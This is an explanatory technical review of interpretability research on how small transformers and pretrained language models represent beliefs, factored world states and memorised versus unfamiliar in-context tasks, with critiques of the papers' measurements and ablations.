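Nobody can list all the factors behind ordinary text, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has separated them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating their own data. They ran five random processes side by side, merged the five outputs at each step into a single token, and trained small transformers to predict the next token. Because they had designed the processes, they could calculate what an ideal predictor would need to remember and compare it with the models' hidden states.

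### Beliefs about a hidden state

Three of the five processes are hidden Markov models, which have an internal state that an observer cannot see. At each step the state may change at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the process emits a symbol that gives a clue to the new state. All three are of a type called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. In the main experiment, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The process then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

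An observer who knows these rules but has seen no symbols believes that each state has probability 1/3. After the symbol 0, Bayes' rule changes this belief to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second 0 would change it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), whereas a 1 would change it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Shai and colleagues call such a list of numbers a predictive vector. Two histories with the same vector give the same predictions for all later symbols. Because the three numbers add up to 1, only two can vary freely, and every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that result from different histories form a fractal pattern in that triangle.

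Earlier work found such patterns in transformers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers on data from known hidden Markov models and used linear regression to map each of the transformers' hidden states to the belief an ideal observer would hold at that point. The five-process experiment tests how a model stores several beliefs at once.

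### Storing two beliefs

Suppose that two processes each have two hidden states, A and B. An observer believes that the first process is in A with probability 0.7 and that the second is in A with probability 0.2. If the beliefs are independent, multiplying them gives the probability of each combination:

| | Second process in A | Second process in B |
|---|---|---|
| First process in A | 0.14 | 0.56 |
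| First process in B | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A joint representation stores the whole table, which has three free dimensions because the four numbers add up to 1. A factored representation stores only 0.7 and 0.2. It loses nothing, because multiplying the two numbers and their complements gives back the table. But if the two processes are certain to be in the same state, and A and B are equally likely, the table has 0.5 in two opposite corners and 0 in the others. Each process is then in A with probability 0.5, so the factored representation gives 0.25 in every cell and loses the correlation.

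Linear regression alone cannot show which representation a model uses. Each belief is a sum of entries in the table, 0.7 for the top row and 0.2 for the left column, so a linear readout can extract both beliefs from a joint representation too. The number of dimensions is more informative. The tables produced by multiplying two beliefs form a curved surface that spans all three dimensions of the space of tables. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, therefore finds three dimensions in a joint representation and two in a factored one. The difference grows quickly with more processes. For N processes with three states each, a joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and a factored one needs 2N.

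### When beliefs stay separable

Whether the factored form remains sufficient depends on what each new token reveals. The condition is conditional independence. For any given token, the probability that the processes move from states i and j to states i′ and j′ while emitting that token must be a product, T₁(i→i′) · T₂(j→j′). If the old beliefs are b₁(i) and b₂(j), the new joint belief is proportional to

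Σᵢⱼ b₁(i) b₂(j) T₁(i→i′) T₂(j→j′) = [Σᵢ b₁(i) T₁(i→i′)] · [Σⱼ b₂(j) T₂(j→j′)]

This is again a product, so an observer who starts with independent beliefs can update each one without consulting the other.

Beliefs can factor even when the processes influence each other. For example, the first process's output could determine the rules by which the second changes. If the token reveals that output, the observer knows which rules applied, and the beliefs still factor. They stop factoring if a token reveals something only about the combination of the processes' states. An observer who assigns probability 0.5 to each state of each process, and then learns only that both are in the same state, ends up with the correlated table from the last example.

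Shai and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, a linear map can convert the joint representation into one with an orthogonal subspace for each factor, without losing information. The proof does not imply that a model will use orthogonal subspaces, because linearly independent ones would preserve the same information in the same number of dimensions. They hypothesise separately that transformers tend towards orthogonal subspaces, even when a larger representation would give better predictions, and call this the Factored World Hypothesis.

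### Five processes in one token

The other two processes in the experiment are Bloch Walks, which simulate repeated interactions with a quantum bit. Each emits one of four symbols per step. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce a Bloch Walk, but its predictive vector also has two free dimensions.

The five outputs z₁ to z₅ determine a token number:

z₁ + 3z₂ + 9z₃ + 27z₄ + 108z₅

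For example, the outputs 2, 0, 1, 3 and 1 become token 200. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The model uses the token numbers only as labels. Each token has its own embedding, which starts out random, so at first the embeddings don't reflect which tokens share an output from the same process.

The main model was a transformer with four layers, three attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. It trained on sequences of eight tokens. The five predictive vectors have 5 × 2 = 10 free dimensions if the model stores them separately. A joint representation has 3⁵ − 1 = 242, though 135 dimensions would contain 95% of its variance.

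After training, linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the hidden states after the last layer. PCA showed that 95% of the variance in these hidden states lay in 11 dimensions, compared with about 100 before training. The residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, so the model might have used the factored form only for lack of space. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained wider models, with up to 480 dimensions, and these learned the factored form too. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference. They did not use weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, so it cannot explain the compression.

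Another experiment used a chain of processes in which the outputs of earlier processes changed the rules of later ones. The beliefs remain separable in this case, and the hidden states used about 10 dimensions.

### Are the subspaces orthogonal?

To measure the angles between factors, Shai and colleagues first found each factor's subspace. They fixed the output sequences of four processes, varied the sequence of the fifth, and subtracted the mean hidden state for that fixed setting, which left the variation due to the fifth process. They repeated this for many fixed settings, applied PCA to the combined results, and did the same for every other process.

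One of the two tests compares how many dimensions are needed to explain 95% of the variance, for each process separately and for all the data together. After training, the counts for the five processes added up to 14, and the combined data needed 12. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined figure, which means the factors shared directions. The sum of 14 is higher than the predicted 10, apparently because the two Bloch Walks each needed four dimensions instead of two.

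They treat matching dimension counts as evidence of orthogonality, but the counts only show that the subspaces are close to linearly independent. Suppose that two factors each vary along a line, by equal amounts, and that the lines are 30 degrees apart. The first principal component of the combined data then holds 93% of the variance, so reaching 95% takes two dimensions. Each factor takes one dimension on its own, so the separate counts add up to the combined count even though the cosine between the lines is 0.87.

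Their other test measures the angles between subspaces directly, using the same overlap score as Yan and colleagues. The subspaces of different factors overlapped substantially in untrained models. During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only between each factor's first two principal components, which is the number of dimensions a predictive vector needs. Later components still overlapped, but they contained comparatively little of the variance, and the first two were enough to reconstruct most of the pattern of beliefs. The fall in overlap is better evidence of separation than a small final overlap alone would be.

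The result fits Huang and Hahn's explanation that only features that occur together need orthogonal directions. A single process is in only one state at a time, while all five processes are always running. Within a factor's subspace, the vectors for different histories are not orthogonal, and the vectors are closer when the histories lead to more similar predictions.

Separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP sublayer. After training, the embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the 432 token vectors varied mainly in about 12 dimensions. Twelve is the expected number if each embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each process's output. The vectors for three possible outputs form a triangle, which has two dimensions, and those for four form a tetrahedron, which has three. Three processes had three possible outputs and two had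 four, giving 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Different principal components also sorted the tokens by the outputs of different processes. The model learned this structure from the statistics of the sequences alone.

### Could the output layer explain it?

Part of the structure may come from how a transformer turns its final hidden state into probabilities. The token scores are a linear function of that state and equal the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a shared constant. If the five processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, one for each process's output, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A linear layer can produce that sum directly from a hidden state that adds together one vector per process. A hidden state that stores a table of joint beliefs is a poor fit, because a linear layer cannot take logarithms.

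The output layer therefore favours a factored form at the point where the main measurements took place. This explanation is narrower than one based on a general tendency to separate the parts of the world, and it doesn't require the model to represent the processes' hidden states. As Shai and colleagues acknowledge, the belief about each process in their data corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of its next output, so a representation of either contains the same information. However, the structure in the embeddings shows that the separation is not confined to the last layer.

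The same ambiguity arises in larger models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether changing a language model's representation of a belief changes its later representations and output. Part of a belief determines the next-token probabilities, and this part alone could produce the effects. The paper therefore also changes beliefs along a direction that leaves the next-token probabilities the same, and reports that this has a privileged effect on the model's representations.

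### Noise that makes the factored form inaccurate

In the experiments so far, a factored representation loses nothing. Shai and colleagues next made such a representation inaccurate by sending the tokens through a noisy channel. The channel had a probability ε of replacing each token with a random one, and the model had no way to distinguish these from the genuine tokens.

This noise makes the beliefs about different processes depend on each other. Suppose the two processes with states A and B are each equally likely to be in either state, and a token shows both states correctly half the time and is otherwise random. After a token that shows A for both, the observer should assign a probability of 0.625 to both processes being in A and 0.125 to each of the other combinations. Each process then has a 0.75 probability of being in A. Multiplying the separate beliefs would give a probability of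 0.0625 that both are in B, which is half the correct value. The beliefs are dependent because if the first process is in B, the token must have been random, so it gives no information about the second.

The noise levels tested ranged from 0.1% to 50%. At every level, the hidden states shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Up to a noise level of 5%, they stayed close to the factored form for the rest of training. At 10% and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions, which improved the model's predictions. Even at 50%, the spread of variance at the end of training resembled the factored prediction more than the joint one.

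Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias, a tendency of the architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. They argue that a model simply finding the lowest-loss solution would not pass through the factored form first. But gradient descent doesn't go straight to the lowest loss. It usually learns whatever reduces the loss fastest, and separate beliefs about five processes may bring most of the early improvement, with the correlations adding a smaller gain that takes longer to learn. The order of learning would then reflect how much each kind of information helps with prediction, without requiring a bias towards orthogonal subspaces. For the noisy data, they also report only numbers of dimensions, not overlaps between factors.

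Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, made the factored form inaccurate in another way, by hiding part of the data. They generated sequences from two random processes, which they call agents, where the output of each is an input to the other. The beliefs about the two agents factor if the model receives both outputs, but become correlated if it receives only one. Transformers trained on both outputs needed 16 dimensions on average for 95% of the variance, while those trained on one needed 27 or 28. The models trained on one output had the larger representation in all ten comparisons, although the difference disappeared at a threshold of 80%. This suggests that the transformers did not keep a compact factored form when the beliefs no longer factored.

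### Recurrent networks

If the output layer or the order of learning is responsible, other architectures should show something similar. Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with independent processes on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single hidden vector forward. A simple recurrent network with a 32-dimensional hidden vector closely matched the transformers, with about 95% of its variance in 10 dimensions. With a 64-dimensional vector, the same share took up about 16 dimensions. In LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain, the variance was similarly spread out even with a 32-dimensional vector.

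Linear regression recovered all five beliefs in every network. A simple recurrent network had 256 dimensions, enough for the full joint form, but it also stayed much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. So the factored form is not specific to attention. The transformers followed it more closely, though, and Shai and colleagues leave open why.

### Changing one belief at a time

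None of these experiments tests how changing a hidden state affects the output. The appendices to *Transformers learn factored representations* contain more measurements of geometry, but no ablation or steering. Ehrlich and colleagues did intervene on hidden states, in transformers of the same size trained on their interacting agents.

They first fitted the final hidden state as a sum of one linear term per agent:

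h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the correct beliefs about the two agents, and the matrices E₁ and E₂ describe how the model encodes them. To replace the belief about the first agent with a belief b₁′ from another sequence, they added E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the hidden state. They then compared the model's prediction with the ideal prediction for b₁′ and the unchanged b₂. In most set-ups, the edit closed 96.5% to 99.6% of the gap between no effect and the ideal result.

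The edit worked less well in two set-ups that included a process called the simple nonunifilar source. It closed 69% to 90% of the gap in three of the four cases. In the fourth, it moved the prediction further from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues have not found the cause.

The successful edits did not depend on orthogonal subspaces. The overlap between the encodings of different agents ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 across the set-ups. In the models with two agents, random subspaces of the same sizes would have an expected overlap below 0.1. Ehrlich and colleagues also removed the part of each edit that lay in the other agents' subspaces. This took away 23% to 66% of the edit but changed the result by at most 9 percentage points in the set-ups where the original edit had worked. An output layer can evidently respond correctly to a change in one belief even when the encodings overlap, as one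 would expect if its readouts cancel the interference.

These results apply only to the last step of the computation, because the edit comes after all four layers and can affect only the final normalisation and the output layer. They don't show whether earlier layers update the beliefs separately.

The interventions also showed that regression can pick out the wrong directions when used to locate a representation. For a given agent, the directions a linear readout used to recover the belief were nearly orthogonal to the directions in which the model encodes it, with an average overlap of 0.05. Readouts sometimes relied on low-variance directions that correlate with the belief but barely affect the output. Angles between readout directions can therefore be a poor guide to how a model arranges its factors. Varying one process at a time avoids this problem because it measures the variation in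 the hidden states directly.

### Familiar histories in new combinations

Shai and colleagues did not design their experiments to test OOD generalisation. They drew training and test sequences from the same processes and held out no combinations of factors. The claim that the factored form helps compositional generalisation is an inference from the geometry, based on the argument that orthogonal factors do not interfere with each other's readouts.

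The models had to handle sequences that were not in their training data. There are about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, and 500,000 training steps with 25,000 sequences each cover at most 12.5 billion of them. By contrast, a single Mess3 process has only 6,561 possible output sequences of that length, and a Bloch Walk has 65,536. Almost every new sequence was therefore a new combination of output sequences that had probably each appeared in training. The accurate recovery of all five beliefs suggests the models could handle such combinations. But these combinations were missing from the training data only by chance, and the data contained many similar ones.

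A stricter test would systematically exclude some combinations from the training data. Leaving out some of the 432 tokens would not work, because their embeddings would never be trained and would stay random. The test would instead have to represent each process's output as a separate token, or exclude longer patterns, such as certain histories of one process occurring alongside certain histories of another. Either kind of exclusion would make the processes statistically dependent in the training data. A model that predicted those data perfectly would have to learn that the excluded combinations never occur, so the training objective would no longer favour treating the processes as independent.

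## Can familiar and unfamiliar tasks be handled in separate subspaces?

In the experiments with five merged processes, the training and test sequences came from the same processes. Yan and colleagues studied what changes when the process is new to the model. They trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks, tested them on tasks outside that set, and looked for the parts of the hidden state that the predictions depend on. They conclude that one model can use different methods to infer tasks it has memorised and tasks it has not, and that these methods rely on nearly orthogonal subspaces.

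### Dice, Markov chains and regression

The three main experiments use the loaded dice described earlier, Markov chains and linear regression. In each, the model has to infer the task from the sequence. For the dice, a task is a list of six probabilities, which Yan and colleagues draw uniformly from all possible lists. For the Markov chains, which use six tokens, it is a table of 36 probabilities, one for each pair of current and next token. For linear regression, it is a list w of six weights. A regression sequence alternates between inputs x, each a list of six random numbers, and outputs y = w·x plus noise. The model has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

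As with the dice, the unfamiliar chains and weights are fresh draws from the same distributions as the training tasks.

### Retrieving a memorised task

Yan and colleagues compute each task's vector by averaging the hidden states from late in many of its sequences, when the context has made the task clear, and subtracting the average over all tasks. They start with models trained on three tasks. The three task vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle.

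Other researchers define task vectors differently. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, for example, proposes that a task vector encodes a single demonstration, distilled from those in the prompt. Yan and colleagues' averages do not seem to be an artefact of their method, at least in the Markov model. When they removed the effect of the current token and clustered the hidden states into three groups without using task labels, the groups matched the tasks perfectly and gave nearly the same vectors.

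Early in a sequence, several tasks may still fit the evidence. Suppose dice A, B and C are equally common and land on six with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. After two sixes in a row, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 3%, 13% and 83% that the die is A, B and C respectively. The best prediction weights the three dice by these probabilities, which gives a probability of about 0.45 for another six.

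The models represent this uncertainty as a point inside the triangle:

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

As before, μ is the average hidden state at that position and ν depends on the current token. The weights β are positive, add up to 1, and approximate the Bayesian probabilities of the three tasks. In the Markov model, they accounted for 98% of the variance in those probabilities, compared with 16% for weights computed from random vectors of the same length. Yan and colleagues call this way of making predictions "Bayesian task retrieval".

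An intervention showed that the models use this information. Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state in the task plane with a random mixture of the task vectors. They compared the model's output with the ideal prediction for that mixture using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The intervention reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. In the regression model, it reduced the typical error from 2.8 to 1.1.

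The positions of the corners within the plane also matter. When Yan and colleagues rotated the three vectors by random angles within the plane, the divergence in the Markov model fell only to 0.14 on average. Steering towards the single most likely task instead of the full mixture left the divergence at 0.09, so the model blends tasks rather than picking one.

### Learning a new task from the context

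Retrieval cannot handle a die that differs from all the memorised ones. Suppose a new die lands on six 80 times in 100 rolls. A model that has memorised only A, B and C will put almost all the weight on C and predict a six with probability 0.5.

A better method is to count. If every list of six probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability that the next roll is a, after t rolls of which nₐ were a, is

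(nₐ + 1) / (t + 6)

For the new die, this gives 81/106, or 0.76. The same rule works for a Markov chain if the model counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. For regression, the corresponding method is ridge regression, which fits the weights to the earlier pairs while keeping the weights slightly closer to zero.

Yan and colleagues call this extrapolative task learning. It is also Bayesian, but it starts by assuming that any die is possible, whereas retrieval considers only the dice in the training set. It also needs a running summary of the rolls from the context, rather than a list of weights for known dice.

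### How task diversity changes the method

Yan and colleagues mixed common and rare tasks to get both methods into one model. Three major tasks make up 90% of the training sequences, and a pool of 0 to 1,024 minor tasks shares the other 10%. The dice and Markov models train on 3.84 million sequences, so each minor task appears in about 384,000 of them if the pool has one task and about 375 if it has 1,024.

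They compared each model's predictions with the ideal predictions of the two methods, retrieval and extrapolation. With few minor tasks, or early in training, the models were closer to retrieval. With many minor tasks and longer training, they were closer to extrapolation and also predicted unfamiliar tasks better. The Markov model switched from retrieval to extrapolation at about 150 minor tasks.

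This fits earlier work. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that transformers trained on up to about 64 regression tasks matched the ideal predictor for those tasks but could not solve new ones. Once the number of training tasks passed a threshold, the transformers could solve new tasks too. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derived such a transition mathematically for a simplified transformer, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition persists when the training tasks have more structure, whatever tasks the model is tested on.

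The range of the training tasks may matter as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task was a point on a sphere, and the training tasks covered a cap around one pole. Transformers succeeded on tasks near the opposite pole only if the cap extended at least about 120 degrees from its centre. The unfamiliar tasks of Yan and colleagues are easier in this respect because they come from the region the training tasks already cover.

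Adding minor tasks also leaves less data for each one, and a small model may not have room to memorise them all. Yan and colleagues tried to separate these effects in the Markov experiment. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions moved the switch from about 32 minor tasks to about 390 but did not remove it. When they raised the total share of minor tasks so that each kept the same amount of data, the model stayed closer to retrieval with up to 256 tasks. They conclude that the switch comes from the shrinking amount of data per task, not from the number of tasks.

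One of their own runs suggests that this is too simple. They trained a model on 1,024 minor tasks that together made up 80% of the data, so each task had a share of 0.078%, the same as if 128 tasks had made up 10%. A model with 128 such tasks would be just on the retrieval side of the switch, but the model with 1,024 was clearly on the extrapolation side. The number of tasks, or their combined share of the data, must therefore matter as well.

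### Why a plane is not enough for new tasks

Yan and colleagues prove a theorem about why extrapolation needs more than the task plane. A die's six probabilities add up to 1, so they can vary in five dimensions, while the three task vectors span only two. The plane has infinitely many points, so every possible die could have its own, but it is difficult to keep those points far enough apart.

The dice within some distance of a given die form a five-dimensional ball. If two dice count as different when they are at least a tenth of that distance apart, the ball contains at least 10⁵ (100,000) dice that all differ from each other. Fitting 100,000 points into a flat disc requires gaps between neighbours as small as 1/158 of the disc's radius, whereas in five dimensions the gaps could remain a tenth of the radius. If the hidden states stayed in the plane, later layers would have to turn tiny differences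 between them into large differences between predictions, and any noise would grow by the same factor.

The theorem sets a limit on how steeply the predictions can change with the hidden state. It then gives a minimum distance that some hidden states must move away from the plane if the predictions for new tasks are to be accurate. In its simplest form, the bound is

distance ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

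where d₀ is the number of dimensions in which the predictions vary and k is the dimension of the task subspace. L is the steepness limit, δ is the largest prediction error, C is the diameter of the region that the hidden states occupy, and c depends on how much the predictions vary.

For these experiments, the guaranteed distance is small or zero. By the definitions of c and C, the right-hand side can be positive only if d₀ is more than about 3.2 times k, but for three dice d₀ is only 2.5 times k. The full version of the theorem allows finer spacings and gives a positive distance, but at most about 6% of the diameter C. The theorem covers only discrete outputs, so it does not apply to the regression task.

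More importantly, the theorem proves only that hidden states leave the plane, not that they leave it at a right angle. In the room example, the hidden state (2, 1, 2) is well above the floor, but 56% of its squared length still lies along the floor. A model could likewise satisfy the theorem by adding new directions for unfamiliar tasks while still using the old ones. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the new directions are orthogonal to the plane.

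### What happens during training

Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states from unfamiliar tasks over many sequences, so that differences between individual sequences would largely cancel. They then measured the projection R² of the averaged states, which is the share of their variation that lies in the plane of the three major task vectors.

Early in training, R² was high in all three experiments, whatever the number of minor tasks. It stayed high in models with few minor tasks, but in models with 1,024 it fell towards zero at roughly the same time as the predictions moved from retrieval to extrapolation. Correspondingly, hidden states from unfamiliar sequences ended up far outside the triangle of task vectors in the models with 1,024 minor tasks, while they stayed inside or near it in models without any.

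The fall in R² is more informative than its low final value, which could occur by chance. But R² measures where the hidden states vary, not which part of that variation the model uses for its predictions.

### Removing one subspace at a time

To find out which parts of the hidden state the model uses, Yan and colleagues suppressed two parts separately and recorded which predictions became worse. The first was the plane of the three major task vectors. The second was a small subspace orthogonal to that plane, which we can call the context subspace.

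To find the context subspace, they started with random directions orthogonal to the task plane and optimised them so that suppressing them would damage predictions on minor tasks as much as possible. They searched for six directions in the dice and Markov models and two in the regression model. They excluded most of the directions that encode the current token, because suppressing those would damage predictions on every task. They then tested the resulting subspace on new sequences, including some from unfamiliar tasks.

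The table shows the damage as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is how much the context reduces the model's loss. At 100%, the context no longer helps.

| Experiment and layers | Task plane suppressed: major tasks | Task plane suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Context subspace suppressed: major tasks | Context subspace suppressed: unfamiliar tasks | Random directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
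| Dice, layers 1–4 | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains, layers 2–4 | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Regression, layers 9–12 | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

Each intervention severely damages one kind of prediction and largely spares the other, a pattern called a double dissociation. The last column shows a control, in which suppressing the same number of random directions orthogonal to the task plane had almost no effect. The damage to unfamiliar tasks therefore depends on which directions are suppressed.

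Yan and colleagues subtracted between 1.5 and 2.5 times the component they were suppressing, which reverses its sign. At a factor of 2.5, a component of 4 becomes −6. Suppressing the task plane can therefore push the model towards the wrong task rather than just hide the right one, which may be why some of the damage exceeds 100%. The comparison between the context subspace and the random directions is fair because both received the same factor, but the percentages do not measure how much damage simply removing a component would do.

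The choice of layers also affects the numbers. Yan and colleagues chose the middle layers partly because the interventions were most selective there. They later repeated the dice and Markov experiments with the layers fixed in advance and new random seeds. Suppressing the task plane then reduced the major tasks' gain by 177% and 130%, and the double dissociation appeared with every seed. However, their layer-by-layer results do not fully match the averages in the table. For regression, the layer-by-layer damage to unfamiliar tasks is about 130–175% in the same four layers for which the table gives 85%. Both sets of results still show the same tasks suffering more.

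The separation disappears at the end of the network. In the last layer of the Markov model, suppressing the context subspace reduced the gain on the major tasks by about 113% and the gain on the unfamiliar tasks by about 65%. By that stage, the hidden state has to contain the next-token prediction for every kind of task. In pretrained language models, too, the directions that carry task information depend on the layer. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang et al. found that the model rotates task vectors from early layers towards task-relevant subspaces, but mostly rescales those from later layers.

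#### What the context subspace contains

If the model solves unfamiliar tasks by counting, the context subspace should contain the counts. Yan and colleagues tested how well simple statistics of the context predict the hidden state's coordinates in that subspace. In the dice model, the frequencies of past rolls explained 35% of the variance in those coordinates at the first layer and 88% at the last.

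The results for the Markov model were less clear. The current token, the position and the frequencies of past transitions together explained at most 4% of the variance in the first three layers, even though suppressing the subspace there severely impaired the model. They explained 61% in the fourth layer and about 80% in the last two. What the subspace encodes in the early layers is unknown.

In the regression model, the estimated output for the current input was the best predictor from the sixth layer onwards. The estimated weights explained almost nothing. The context subspace in that model therefore seems to hold the estimated output rather than a description of the unfamiliar task.

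#### Frequent tasks and the rest

The dissociation does not quite separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. Suppressing the context subspace hurt performance on the minor tasks about as much as on the unfamiliar tasks, even though the minor tasks were in the training data. The optimisation used minor tasks to find that subspace, and the task plane represents only the three major tasks.

The model therefore separates three tasks that it saw very often from all the others, whether or not they occurred in training. This still supports the idea that one model can use two methods, because a task that appears in a few hundred sequences out of millions is hard to memorise. But it does not show that unfamiliar tasks occupy directions orthogonal to everything the model learned from its training tasks.

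### Was the orthogonality built in?

The main weakness of the double dissociation is that Yan and colleagues searched for the context subspace only among directions orthogonal to the task plane, so whatever they found had to be orthogonal to it. If the model handled unfamiliar tasks along directions that were not fully orthogonal to the plane, the search would have returned only the part of them outside the plane, and suppressing that part might have done nearly as much damage.

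The restriction also makes it easier to spare the major tasks, because the intervention never touches the task plane. The small damage to those tasks is still informative, because the model could have needed directions outside that plane for them, and the search used no data from major tasks to avoid such directions. The result shows that the directions most important for unfamiliar tasks are not among those the model needs for major tasks.

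Yan and colleagues partly addressed the weakness with another search, on the Markov model only. This time they looked without any restriction for the two directions whose suppression most harms performance on unfamiliar tasks, and measured their overlap with the task plane. For comparison, 2,000 random two-dimensional subspaces had an average overlap of 0.016 with the plane, and 95% of the overlaps were between about 0.002 and 0.043.

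| Layer | Overlap of the most damaging directions with the task plane | Compared with random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | Above the range |
| 1 | 0.079 | Above the range |
| 2 | 0.004 | Within the range |
| 3 | 0.014 | Within the range |
| 4 | 0.015 | Within the range |
| 5 | 0.025 | Within the range |

In the middle and late layers, the most damaging directions were about as orthogonal to the task plane as random ones, even though nothing forced them to be. Their overlap with the plane was higher early in training, between 0.08 and 0.14 during the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, or five to nine times the random average. It then dropped into the random range while the model was switching to extrapolation. This is the best evidence in the study that training produces the separation.

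The evidence is incomplete because the unrestricted search covered two directions, while the double dissociation in the same model used six. The other four might overlap more with the plane if they were also found by an unrestricted search. Yan and colleagues repeated the search on a model with 64 minor tasks and found similarly low overlaps in layers 2 to 5. Their comparison of predictions shows that a Markov model with 64 minor tasks is still closer to retrieval than to extrapolation. A model can therefore have these orthogonal directions before extrapolation becomes its main method.

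A different measurement gave a much higher overlap. Yan and colleagues used linear regression to find the subspace in which hidden states from unfamiliar chains reflect the transition frequencies. In the model with 1,024 minor tasks, this subspace's overlap with the task plane was between 0.84 and 0.995 in layers 0 to 3, and fell below 0.1 only in the last two layers. So the plane does contain information about unfamiliar chains. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model uses it to represent which of the major tasks an unfamiliar one resembles. In layers 2 and 3, then, the directions most important for the predictions are orthogonal to the task plane, but the whole representation of an unfamiliar task is not.

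### Why the directions might be orthogonal

Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that later layers use the hidden state's position in the task plane as a set of probabilities for the memorised tasks. Counts stored in the same plane would distort those probabilities and worsen predictions for the major tasks. Since these tasks make up 90% of the training data, gradient descent would strongly favour moving the counts out of the plane. The overlap falls as extrapolation develops, which supports this explanation.

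However, later layers could cancel the interference, as the readouts discussed earlier can, with little loss if there are few directions and little noise. The explanation therefore gives a reason to keep the overlap low, but not to reduce it to chance level.

The explanation also assumes that both kinds of information are present at once. Huang and Hahn's toy network needed orthogonal directions only for features that occur together. A sequence comes from either a major task or some other task, so the two signals could share a plane if the model produced only one at a time. The explanation works if the model also counts tokens in sequences from major tasks, which is plausible at the start of a sequence, when the task is still unclear. One could test this by measuring how strongly the context subspace reflects the counts in those sequences.

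### Longer dependencies

In the experiments described so far, the next token depends on the task and at most one earlier token. Yan and colleagues extended the Markov experiment to chains of order w, in which the next token depends on the last w tokens. With eight possible tokens, the switch from retrieval to extrapolation came at about 360 minor tasks for order one, 70 for order two and 10 for order three. With only two possible tokens, the switch still occurred at order ten.

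The search for a context subspace was repeated at orders one to three. Suppressing the subspace increased the loss on unfamiliar chains much more than suppressing random directions did, and in most layers it had only a small effect on the major tasks. But at orders two and three, the models predicted unfamiliar chains hardly better than a uniform guess even before the intervention, so only the first-order results connect the subspace to successful generalisation.

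The approach fails completely in an experiment with brackets. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of (()()), and there are 16,796 possible strings. Yan and colleagues generated a sequence of random tokens, then inserted the string's brackets in order at random positions. To predict the next bracket, the model has to infer which strings are consistent with all the brackets so far.

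The trained model did not rely on a count of open brackets, although that count could summarise the past. The count left 58–84% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full list of earlier brackets left only about 3%. Because the hidden state keeps changing with the whole history, it does not settle into one vector for the task and another for the latest token. The definition of a task vector no longer applies, so it makes little sense to ask whether unfamiliar tasks are orthogonal to the task vectors. Natural language also has long-range dependencies, and Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural data allow such a compact summary of the past.

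### Pretrained language models

They nevertheless looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 simple word functions, such as translating a word into French or giving its antonym. Each prompt contained 20 examples followed by a new word. They made an unnatural variant of each familiar task, for example by asking for the first letter of the input word or for the usual answer spelled backwards.

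For each model, the comparison uses the layer where the task vectors best described the familiar tasks, which was always near the middle of the network. R² in that layer was between 0.51 and 0.70 for the familiar tasks. For the unnatural variants it was at most 0.12, except in Gemma-3-4B, where even ordinary prose has a high R². Gemma-3-4B also had the highest median accuracy on the word tasks, at 80%, so a model can evidently perform well without a clear separation by this measure.

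The weights on the task vectors behaved much as in the small models. After one example, the largest weight was on the right task about as often as chance. After 20 examples, it was on the right task every time in all 12 models. Yan and colleagues found a similar progression for personas in an instruction-tuned Llama model. As they added statements by one persona to the prompt, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 to 0.95. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives independent evidence that such representations matter for familiar tasks. Across several Gemma and Llama models, the quality of the task encoding predicted how well the model performed the task.

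The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is much weaker. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the pretrained models, so they have not shown that any subspace is necessary for the unnatural variants. Low R² could also mean that the model failed to recognise a task, since ordinary prose gives almost the same values. This is unlikely to fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 33%, 53% and 73% of prompts correctly on the three variants with reported accuracy.

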